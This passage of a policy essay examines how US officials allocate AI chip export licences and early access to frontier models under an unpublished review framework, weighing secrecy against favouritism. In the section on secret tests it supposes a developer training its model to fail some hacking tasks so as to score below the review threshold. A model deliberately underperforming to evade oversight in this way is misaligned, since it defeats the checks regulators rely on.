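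Chips that stayed below the performance limit could still be blocked. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked chips that Nvidia had customised to meet the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The administration later approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials were concerned that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

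The January 2026 rule makes this kind of redesign much less useful. According to its summary, case-by-case review is only for chips that were already on sale in the United States. The volume cap has a similar effect because it is set at 50 per cent of American sales, which would be zero for a chip made only for China. Hardt and colleagues' jury likewise sets its rule with gaming in mind.

But a newer limit has given companies another threshold to stay below. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies above a combined processing performance of 12 million. It takes 758 H200s to exceed that, while three racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system total about 11.7 million, just below the limit. BIS counts linked data centres together to stop companies from splitting their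 capacity. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

Fixed limits leave little room for favouritism, because anyone can check a chip against them using its data sheet. Case-by-case review is harder for chipmakers to design around, but it gives officials more chances to help a friend. Under the January rule, fixed limits determine who can ask for a review, and officials then use their discretion to decide who gets a licence. An applicant's connections therefore matter mostly during the review.

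### What Congress sees and the public does not

The Export Control Reform Act exempts licence applications and the decisions on them from public disclosure, so freedom of information requests for them fail unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The chair of a responsible congressional committee, or its most senior opposition member, can demand the information, as Congressman Meeks did over the H200 chip. The committee can publish what it receives only if it decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

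Since August 2025, U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, has required the Commerce Secretary to report each year to one House and one Senate committee on each licence application the Act covers. The report must give the applicant, the product, the buyer and its location, the estimated value, the submission date and the decision. It must also list the inspections officials made to see how buyers were using the goods. It need not include the reasons for a decision, the views of the other departments, or contacts between officials and applicants.

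Everything in the report except the overall statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and the law does not require anyone to publish those statistics. The first report was due by 19 August 2026. It is unclear whether the committees received it, and nobody is required to announce that they did.

Even if the report had arrived on time, it would probably have left out the H200 licences, the most valuable chip licences of 2026. The law requires regular reports only on buyers that BIS has already restricted by putting them on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and the January rule excludes those same companies from case-by-case review. Tencent is on a different list, kept by the Pentagon, so its licences fall outside the report.

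Exporters have good reasons to want some of this kept confidential. An application under the January rule describes the buyer's physical security, which could help a thief, and lists its customers, which could help a competitor. Publicity about orders may also lead Chinese companies to choose Chinese suppliers instead, because their government wants to promote Chinese chips and has been slow to let them import American ones.

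BIS made a different argument after a senior Republican on the House committee released figures in 2021 showing 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for suppliers to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process". That is a fair criticism of occasional releases, which politicians time to suit themselves, but publishing the same figures every quarter would address it as well as secrecy does.

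There are strong reasons to keep security plans, prices and customer lists confidential. The reasons are weaker for the name of a buyer and the number of chips approved, particularly a year after the decision. They do not apply to the factors that officials weigh in a case-by-case review, because publishing those factors would reveal nothing about any company.

### The records released in November 2026

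Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November (the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). They cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. By then BIS had approved 879,868 chips in 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) listed the four buyers that the committee highlighted. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) also reported how much of each request BIS had granted and when the Pentagon had listed each company as linked to China's military.

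| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of request | On the Pentagon's list when BIS approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 per cent | No, listed in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | No, listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | No, listed in June 2026 |

Together these companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, which led to reports that nearly a third had gone to companies on the Pentagon's military list. Only Tencent, which accounts for 17 per cent, was on the list at the time of approval. Officials had some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had added them in February and then quickly withdrawn the listing. Being on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not in itself rule out a licence.

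Nvidia and AMD themselves rated the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone else as "low" in every application, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), which quoted the committee. A rating that is the same in every application cannot help officials decide which ones need a closer look.

Two of the approved companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, appeared to have no staff at their listed addresses, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times. New Matrix's address in a Beijing industrial park was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. At Maginfra's address, reporters found a small locked room with a few desks, and people working on the same floor had never seen anyone use it.

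BIS had approved both companies as assemblers of servers for other customers, rather than as final buyers of the chips. New Matrix was only 17 months old, and two of its main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker on the same list. Analysts told the reporters that Maginfra was probably an offshoot of Inspur and that New Matrix might be a front for companies linked to Wise Road. Mast called both companies fake.

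Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which it said had added significant national security requirements. The Insider's *NYT* reported that BIS had earlier said it checks every application carefully. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complies with American export law.

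### Weak vetting or favouritism?

The empty offices are fairly good evidence of weak vetting, but one doubtful approval is not enough to tell whether the cause was carelessness or favouritism. Reporters learned from a visit and from Chinese company records what BIS should have wanted to know before letting anyone handle thousands of restricted chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, BIS may have had information that the reporters lacked, and a company can have workers somewhere other than its registered address.

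The approvals may also have followed the rules in force at the time. BIS had briefly applied an "Affiliates Rule", which automatically extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule*, 2025), so a listed owner did not automatically disqualify a buyer when the H200 applications arrived. The New York Times reported ties to listed firms rather than majority ownership, so the rule might not have stopped these companies anyway.

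The evidence of favouritism in individual licences is much weaker. Tencent's 150,000 chips were split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, so BIS did not visibly favour either exporter in this case. The gap between Tencent and Alibaba looks more suspicious.

The allocations may reflect a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer from each supplier, which would have treated buyers evenly. Alibaba was to get 75,000 chips, all from Nvidia, and Tencent was to get 75,000 each from Nvidia and AMD. Baidu and BYD received fewer. The January rule does not mention such a limit. If there was one, Nvidia and AMD may have known about it, since each asked for exactly 75,000 chips for Tencent. The pattern could also be a coincidence, as it rests on only four buyers.

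BIS may have refused some of the applications for the other 2.5 million chips that Nvidia and AMD requested, and may still have been considering others on 11 May. A test for favouritism would need the result and date of every application, and a measure of each buyer's security risk other than one that officials produced to justify their decisions.

There is more evidence that Nvidia influenced the policy as a whole. The Business Times reported that Trump eased the restrictions after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, with whom he had grown close. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a repost of an article from the partisan site ZeroHedge, adds that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke in January to more than a dozen officials writing the export terms. He reportedly mentioned a meeting with Trump and told them, "He wants this to go fast." If this is accurate, the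 company had access to the people drafting the criteria while the public had no chance to comment. The account needs better sourcing, but it is consistent with The Information's report that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Such pressure could connect the two explanations. An official who rushes every application to please one exporter may approve doubtful buyers without wanting to help any of them. Each approval would look careless, even though favouritism towards the exporter had caused it.

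Congress is also investigating Nvidia's contacts with the government over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about these contacts (*Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The inquiry concerns enforcement of export rules, and it would not show that BIS granted any licence as a favour.

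### Lists of companies that can avoid a licence

Officials can also help a company by putting it on a list that exempts certain transactions from licensing. A listing can be worth more than a single licence because it covers many future sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, made two of these lists more important.

Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise, for example by relying on an "approved" or "authorised" designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up this system with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November rule removed some of the alternatives for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC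 then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

A designer's eligibility for authorisation depends partly on where it has its headquarters. Companies from Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify, but Israeli ones cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An Israeli designer without approved status therefore faced disruption as soon as the rule took effect.

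The process for gaining approved status is partly public. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* reproduces the official list of what a chip designer must submit. The designer has to describe its owners, its chips, their intended uses and any dealings with governments or armed forces, and must agree to inspections. The supplement does not explain how officials will weigh this information. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS noted that an End-user Review Committee decides on applications, and moved the application deadline from April to 31 December 2026. The regulations name the designers that succeed but not those that fail.

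The other list covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going there unless everyone receiving them is on the list. BIS created the list in July through the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies qualify automatically. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the first private companies listed were the Emirati AI company G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list.

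BIS did not explain why it chose these companies. The list includes OpenAI and X.AI but not their competitor Anthropic. Anthropic may have had no plans that required a listing, but readers cannot tell from the rule.

Other companies can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS will consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the process as "undefined", because BIS had given no specific guidance on what a request should contain. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. These three are much more political than the officials who handle ordinary licences, and they use looser criteria.

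In a single sentence of the July rule, BIS also states that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX, an investment company backed by the UAE state. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

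The connection does not prove that MGX got its promise as a favour. The United States had agreed in May 2025 to cooperate with the UAE on AI, and a government might help a state-backed investor for that reason alone. But BIS did not say why it named MGX, and no published criterion explains why other Emirati investors did not get the same promise. The preference is published in the official journal, so an official who now approves an MGX application is following published policy.

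## Access to frontier models: an unpublished US framework

BIS publishes its export rules, including the promise about MGX, in an official journal, but the US government has not published its rules for reviewing frontier models before release or its grounds for deciding who may use those models early. Outsiders have had to piece the system together from an executive order, press reports and filings in a lawsuit.

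### How the government became involved in choosing partners

Anthropic itself chose the early users of Mythos when it started Project Glasswing in April 2026. Executive order 14409 of 2 June gave the government a part in such choices. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up classified tests and design a voluntary framework for developers, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

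On 12 June the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but it led to the suspension of public access worldwide. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing to obtain the framework. According to its *Complaint* (2026), BIS relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model.

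In late June, the government let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but it did not publish their names or explain how agencies had picked them. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, BIS lifted the controls on both models.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. It did so at the government's request and without any public order, according to press coverage cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Within two weeks, the government had restricted one developer by directive and another by private agreement.

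On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The June order had called for it, and the Treasury is responsible for running it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Membership could be valuable because members may hear about dangerous flaws before their competitors do. The White House did not name the members, the terms on which they joined or the programme's legal basis. A senior official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it.

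Officials finished the review framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August, the White House went through the document with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

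US officials cleared some trusted partners at least five weeks before they finished writing the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of government records that includes messages telling AI developers which partners officials had cleared. The earliest message is dated 25 June, and the framework is dated 31 July.

### What "voluntary" covers

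The White House describes participation as voluntary. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, says the order also rules out any new requirement for developers to get a licence or advance clearance before releasing a model. Forlini (2026), a Fortune report on the August meeting, likewise describes the framework as one that companies "may choose" to join.

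The clearance messages suggest a narrower meaning. A developer can decide whether to submit a model, but one that does so apparently needs the government's approval for its early customers. According to Bot Mutiny, the messages went to AI developers and identified partners "cleared for pre-release access". The order envisages the developer and the government choosing partners together, but if the government must clear every name, it has a veto. The index does not show whether officials have ever used it to refuse anyone.

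Developers may also doubt that they can safely decline. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the scheme was "truly voluntary" among the open questions in late July. The June directive had shown that the government could take a model off the market within hours. Suppose a sudden suspension would cost a developer three times as much in lost sales as a 30-day review. The developer should then agree to the review if refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by more than 33 percentage points. This calculation could affect developers' decisions even if officials threatened no one.

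The organisations that want to use the models have even less choice. No developer can give them early access to a model under review unless officials agree, and the officials have no published rules to follow.

### What outsiders know about the rules

The NSA's director decides whether the framework covers a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A small developer with a strong specialised model might not be able to tell from this definition whether its model is covered.

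The framework left out open models, which anyone can download and run. The next day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to them. Developers of open models therefore had to plan for rules that might soon apply to them and that they had mostly not seen.

According to press reports cited by Protect Democracy, the government can hold a covered model for review in a high-security environment for 30 days and log all access to it, with access restricted even for the developer's employees. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. As with chip licences, spreading the work should make favouritism harder, but it may also leave a dissatisfied developer unsure whom to complain to.

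Partner selection seems to begin with the developers. The government told Protect Democracy that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates cyber policy. If so, an organisation needs a developer to put its name forward and officials to clear it.

This matters for favouritism because the two gatekeepers have different interests. Imagine two companies, Fenwick and Larch, that supply software to about the same number of hospitals. Fenwick is a large customer of an AI developer and gets early access to the developer's newest model, but Larch does not. The developer may have left Larch off its list because Larch spends little, or officials may have removed it because of a security concern or because Fenwick has friends in the administration. In each case, Larch would know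 only that nobody contacted it. If Larch buys nothing from any AI developer, officials may never have considered it.

When a developer runs its own early-access programme, favouring its best customers is an ordinary commercial decision. This is harder to justify when early access is part of a government scheme to defend the country's computer systems, because a small water company may need early warning of software flaws more than a bank that spends a thousand times as much on AI.

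The government has published no grounds for clearing or refusing a name beyond the order's general aim of improving cybersecurity. It has also published no way to apply directly, ask for reasons or appeal. When BIS refuses a chip licence, the exporter at least knows that it applied and was refused.

### Firms that had to guess

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner membership might be one of the "hottest tickets" in corporate America. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who was on the partner list.

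Several people described the effects in declarations supporting Protect Democracy's case. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software using frontier models. Legion lost access to both Anthropic models on 12 June without notice, and Rothrock said that neither the directive nor any public statement gave the criteria behind it. He now has to choose which models to build on without knowing whether the government might suspend one of them. He also said that around a hundred organisations reportedly had early access to covered models, and that Legion could neither find out whether its competitors were among them nor apply to join.

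Tom Chavez, whose firm super{set} starts and funds technology companies, said that in more than 25 years he had never had to invest in a sector whose main federal rules he could not read. He argued that secrecy favours established companies, because start-ups have no government-relations staff to find out what the rules are. Hiring a lobbyist at $300,000 a year to learn how the framework works would cost a company with $1 billion in revenue 0.03 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up that has raised $2 million 15 per cent of its money.

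Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, made the related point that investors can price the risk from a burdensome rule if they know what it is, but not from an unknown one. His criticism is useful evidence because he supports reviewing models before release and objects only to the secrecy.

The secrecy also affects lawmakers. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said his colleagues were considering a bill on AI standards that might overlap with the framework, but could not make the two consistent because no member of the legislature was allowed to read the framework.

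Protect Democracy gathered these declarations to show that it needed the documents urgently, and some of the people who made them have money at stake. The quoted accounts also describe uncertainty rather than discrimination. None of these firms reported seeking partner status and losing out to a better-connected rival, and Rothrock complained that he had no way to seek it.

### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

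On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. They included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation.

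The groups' main objection related to favouritism was that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They said it could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it, but gave no example of this happening. They added that Congress could not write sensible AI laws without seeing how the administration was already reviewing models.

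On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, the participants' names and the legal basis. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four and asked the court to order them to release the documents, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that each new model would go through review under rules the public could not see, so records released after a normal delay would be out of date.

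In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join Gold Eagle, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then refused to produce key documents despite an agreement that month.

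The government refused in a letter of 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The index lists the records as follows.

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, the 2015 cyber information law, and privileges for presidential and internal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Privileges for presidential, internal and legal advice |
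| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act protects only properly classified information, but in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the official may have been wrong. The government also said it could not separate out any part that was safe to release, even though it had shown the framework to several companies.

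Withholding the partners' names is easier to justify, because a developer's customer list is commercially sensitive. But that reason does not apply to the standard officials used to clear the names. The index does not show whether that standard was written down. If it was, it may be in the seven-page framework or in a document that the narrowed request did not cover. The index also lists no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle, so those may not exist in writing either.

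The government's only document on its legal authority is a draft that predates the signed order by nine days. As Protect Democracy put it, courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and a company that wanted to challenge its exclusion in court would struggle to say which law officials had broken.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

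### Secret tests and public rules

The best argument for secrecy is that developers and foreign intelligence services could exploit the tests if they were published. Suppose the NSA uses 200 hacking tasks and classes a model as covered if it completes at least 120. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail enough of them to score 115 and avoid the review, though the model would be just as dangerous in real use. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the list which kinds of attack the American government had not thought to test for.

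There is also a security case for hiding some other details. If attackers knew which hundred organisations had the strongest hacking model, they would know where to try to steal access to it. They could also guess that organisations missing from the list had not yet repaired the flaws the model can find. A description of how the government stores models under review might help someone steal them.

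The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy also said the document was still evolving. This is a weaker reason, because the government regularly amends published rules. BIS changed its chip rules several times in 2026. Officials could publish the document and date each version.

Those who want disclosure mostly accept the argument for keeping the tests secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy wanted disclosure of the procedure, the terms, the participants, and the criteria for granting or refusing access, and said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where to draw the line between how the review works, such as who decides and on what grounds,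 and what its tests contain.

| Part of the system | What the public knows | Could publishing it do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and pass marks | That the government can classify them | Yes, it would help developers and adversaries evade the tests |
| Definition of a covered model | Press reports of a loose definition | Slightly, if it revealed the exact threshold |
| Steps and length of the review | Up to 30 days, with some details from the press | Little, if it left out storage and security arrangements |
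| Grounds for clearing partners | A general aim of improving cybersecurity | Little |
| Partners' names | A few that have announced themselves | Yes, for some partners |
| How to apply or appeal | No known procedure | No |

The grounds for clearing partners are harder to game than the tests. If the government gave priority to power grid operators, a company could not easily pretend to be one. Applicants might exaggerate how well they protect their systems, but officials could check those claims.

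Keeping the framework from the public also does little to stop developers from gaming it, because the largest developers, which are the most likely to have a model near the threshold, have already read it. The models of deliberate opacity discussed earlier depend on the people being judged not knowing the rule. Here many of them do know it, and those who do not are smaller developers, would-be partners, Congress and the press. The classified tests may still be secret from everyone, as the security argument requires.

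Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has gone further than Chilson. According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, Taylor argued in August that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools, and that the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. His argument seems more convincing for tests of reliability than for tests of hacking ability, where a developer gains most from knowing the exact tasks.

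### Published rules in Europe and at the companies

A published law, the AI Act of 2024, sets out the European Union's powers to inspect models. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. When it does, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it needs, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying false information.

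Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself, either when the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying with the law or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It must again give its reasons and a deadline. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

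The Act also sets a public threshold for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties for developers. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this category, but none of these provisions obliges it to reveal the questions it will put to a model. The EU has therefore already separated parameters from test contents in roughly the way that Chilson and Protect Democracy suggest.

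A developer can stay just below a threshold based on training compute, as Nvidia did with its chips under the export limits. Such a threshold may also miss an efficiently trained model that is unusually good at hacking. The American tests measure hacking ability directly, which is an advantage and part of the reason for keeping them secret.

The comparison with Europe is limited because Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act govern the regulator's own access to models. The Commission does not use them to choose which companies may use a model early. The articles show that a government can publish its rules for reviewing models, but they give no example of how to select partners.

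The companies' own programmes come closer to publishing their criteria. Anthropic's published priorities for Project Glasswing are broad, but a water company can read them and decide whether to ask for access, which it cannot do under the government's unpublished framework. Nothing indicates that publishing these priorities has helped an attacker.

### Developments up to December

The administration has since published a different document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the meeting of 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of 2026, and a committee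 of independent board members is to review its compliance by the end of January 2027.

These commitments cover how developers control their own models. They do not appear to cover how officials choose trusted partners, and they do not replace the August framework, which was still unpublished in early December. Reviews have continued in the meantime. CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. The public learned of the submission because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive".

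### Is there evidence of favouritism?

No public evidence shows favouritism in any decision on early access. But the opportunity clearly exists, because early access is valuable, officials can veto names on unpublished grounds, and a rejected organisation may never know it was considered.

The lack of evidence of favouritism is not very reassuring, because the government is withholding the records where it would appear. Justin Hendrix, who runs the news site Tech Policy Press, said in a declaration that his staff wanted to investigate whether the programme had favoured "government insiders or benefactors" but could not because so little about it was public.

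The White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. This looks suspicious, but officials had some reason to invite only developers with closed models, because the framework did not apply to open models at the time. That reason would not explain leaving out a small developer of closed models.

The government also treated two rivals differently in June, when it issued Anthropic a 90-minute directive but negotiated an agreement with OpenAI. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that refused to allow some uses of their technology. If the June directive was retaliation, it would count as favouritism, because the decision would have depended on loyalty. But Anthropic's models were already on the market and OpenAI's were not, so officials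 could restrict OpenAI's models without cutting off existing users. Officials may also have judged one company's models more dangerous than the other's. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

ONCD probably has the data for a proper test, because it received the developers' customer lists and knows which names officials cleared. The test would compare how often officials cleared organisations that had donated to the president's party or hired former officials with how often they cleared similar organisations that had done neither. Suppose developers had submitted 150 names, half of them with such connections, and officials had cleared 100. The usual statistical test would have a good chance of detecting favouritism only if the approval rates differed by about 22 percentage points or more, for example 78 per cent for connected organisations and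 56 per cent for the rest. It would probably miss a bias as small as the one in the tariff programme, even with access to every record.

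## Where influence goes when criteria are published

Publishing criteria can make it riskier to seek a favour in a single decision, but companies still want the licences, grants and early access, so they may try other routes, such as persuading officials to change the criteria. Displacement means that influence moves to another channel when the first becomes harder to use or more visible. If displacement were complete, publishing criteria would change how companies get favours without reducing how much they gain.

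### A model with two channels

Suppose a company has 100 units of money and effort to spend on influence. It spends *x* units on swaying individual decisions, which gives it 3√*x* points of influence over them, and *y* units on shaping the rules, which gives it √*y* points of influence over those. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less influence than the one before, just as a tenth meeting with an official probably achieves less than the first.

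The company gets the most influence in total when one more unit would bring the same return in either channel:

3 / (2√*x*) = 1 / (2√*y*).

This gives *x* = 9*y*, so the company spends 90 units on decisions and 10 on rules. If disclosure cuts the return on decisions from 3√*x* to √*x*, the two channels give the same return for the same spending, and the company divides its spending evenly. The table shows the results, rounded to one decimal place, along with two variations.

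| Situation | Spent on decisions | Spent on rules | Influence over decisions | Influence over rules | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 90 | 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| After disclosure | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| After disclosure, if the return on rules triples | 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| After disclosure, if the company can keep unspent money | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

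Disclosure cuts the company's total influence from 31.6 to 14.1, even though its influence over rules rises from 3.2 to 7.1. Someone who studied only the rules might therefore conclude that disclosure had failed. If the returns are *a*√*x* on decisions and *b*√*y* on rules, the most the company can achieve with 100 units is 10 × √(*a*² + *b*²). Disclosure lowers *a* from 3 to 1, so the total gets back to 31.6 only if *b* triples from 1 to 3.

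When criteria are published, companies could try to influence the criteria instead of individual decisions, and this could cancel the reduction in favouritism. Suppose officials used to follow their criteria in a third of cases and otherwise did as they liked. If publication makes them follow the criteria every time, a company that gets a criterion changed affects three times as many decisions as before. The shift in influence is therefore most likely to cancel the reduction in favouritism where officials used to ignore their own criteria.

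Influence over rules may also do more harm, point for point, than influence over decisions, because a rule applies to every applicant and can last for years. In the example, disclosure removes 21.4 points of influence over decisions and adds 3.9 points of influence over rules, so it reduces total harm unless a point of influence over rules is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as a point of influence over decisions.

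In the last row of the table, the budget is no longer fixed. The company can keep what it does not spend, so it stops when another unit of influence is not worth the cost. If this is why it originally stopped at 100, then after disclosure it cuts its spending on decisions to 10 and leaves its spending on rules alone, because the return on rules has not changed. No spending is displaced from decisions to rules unless losing influence over decisions makes influence over rules more valuable. For example, a company that can no longer count on a favour may need an eligibility rule that it can meet.

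### Campaign money

*The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) makes the classic argument for displacement, comparing political money to water, which has to go somewhere. American law limited what a donor could give to a candidate, but the Supreme Court had struck down limits on spending by candidates and others. The paper predicts that if reformers restricted candidates' spending too, donors would give to the parties, and that if reformers then restricted the parties, donors would pay for independent campaigns. A legal limit doesn't change donors' reasons for spending, which are that they care about the result and believe money affects it.

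Their evidence came partly from Wisconsin, where independent spending rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in 1994. In 1998 Russell Feingold, a Wisconsin senator who supported reform, voluntarily limited his campaign's finances. When he began to fall behind, his national party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, paid for a burst of advertising on his behalf.

The Wisconsin figures show money moving into a second channel after a reform. But they come from one state and are not compared with figures from states that had no new limits, so independent spending might have been rising everywhere. They also do not show whether donors ended up with as much influence as before. Issacharoff and Karlan gave a reason to think that independent spending gave donors less influence. It can annoy both the candidate it opposes and the one it supports, who loses control of the campaign,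 so donors had been reluctant to use it.

They worried more about accountability than about the amount of money. A candidate has to win over many voters on many issues, whereas an independent group can campaign on one issue and may not have to reveal who funds it. Publishing criteria could similarly weaken accountability if it moved companies from a recorded application process to private conversations about the rules.

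A contribution limit is stronger than disclosure, however. A donor who has reached the limit cannot legally give the candidate more, while a company facing published criteria can still seek a favour if it accepts the risk of detection. In the American tariff-exemption programme, donations were correlated with approvals even though the criteria were public, so companies there may have had little need to seek influence in another way.

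### Old favours in a new formula

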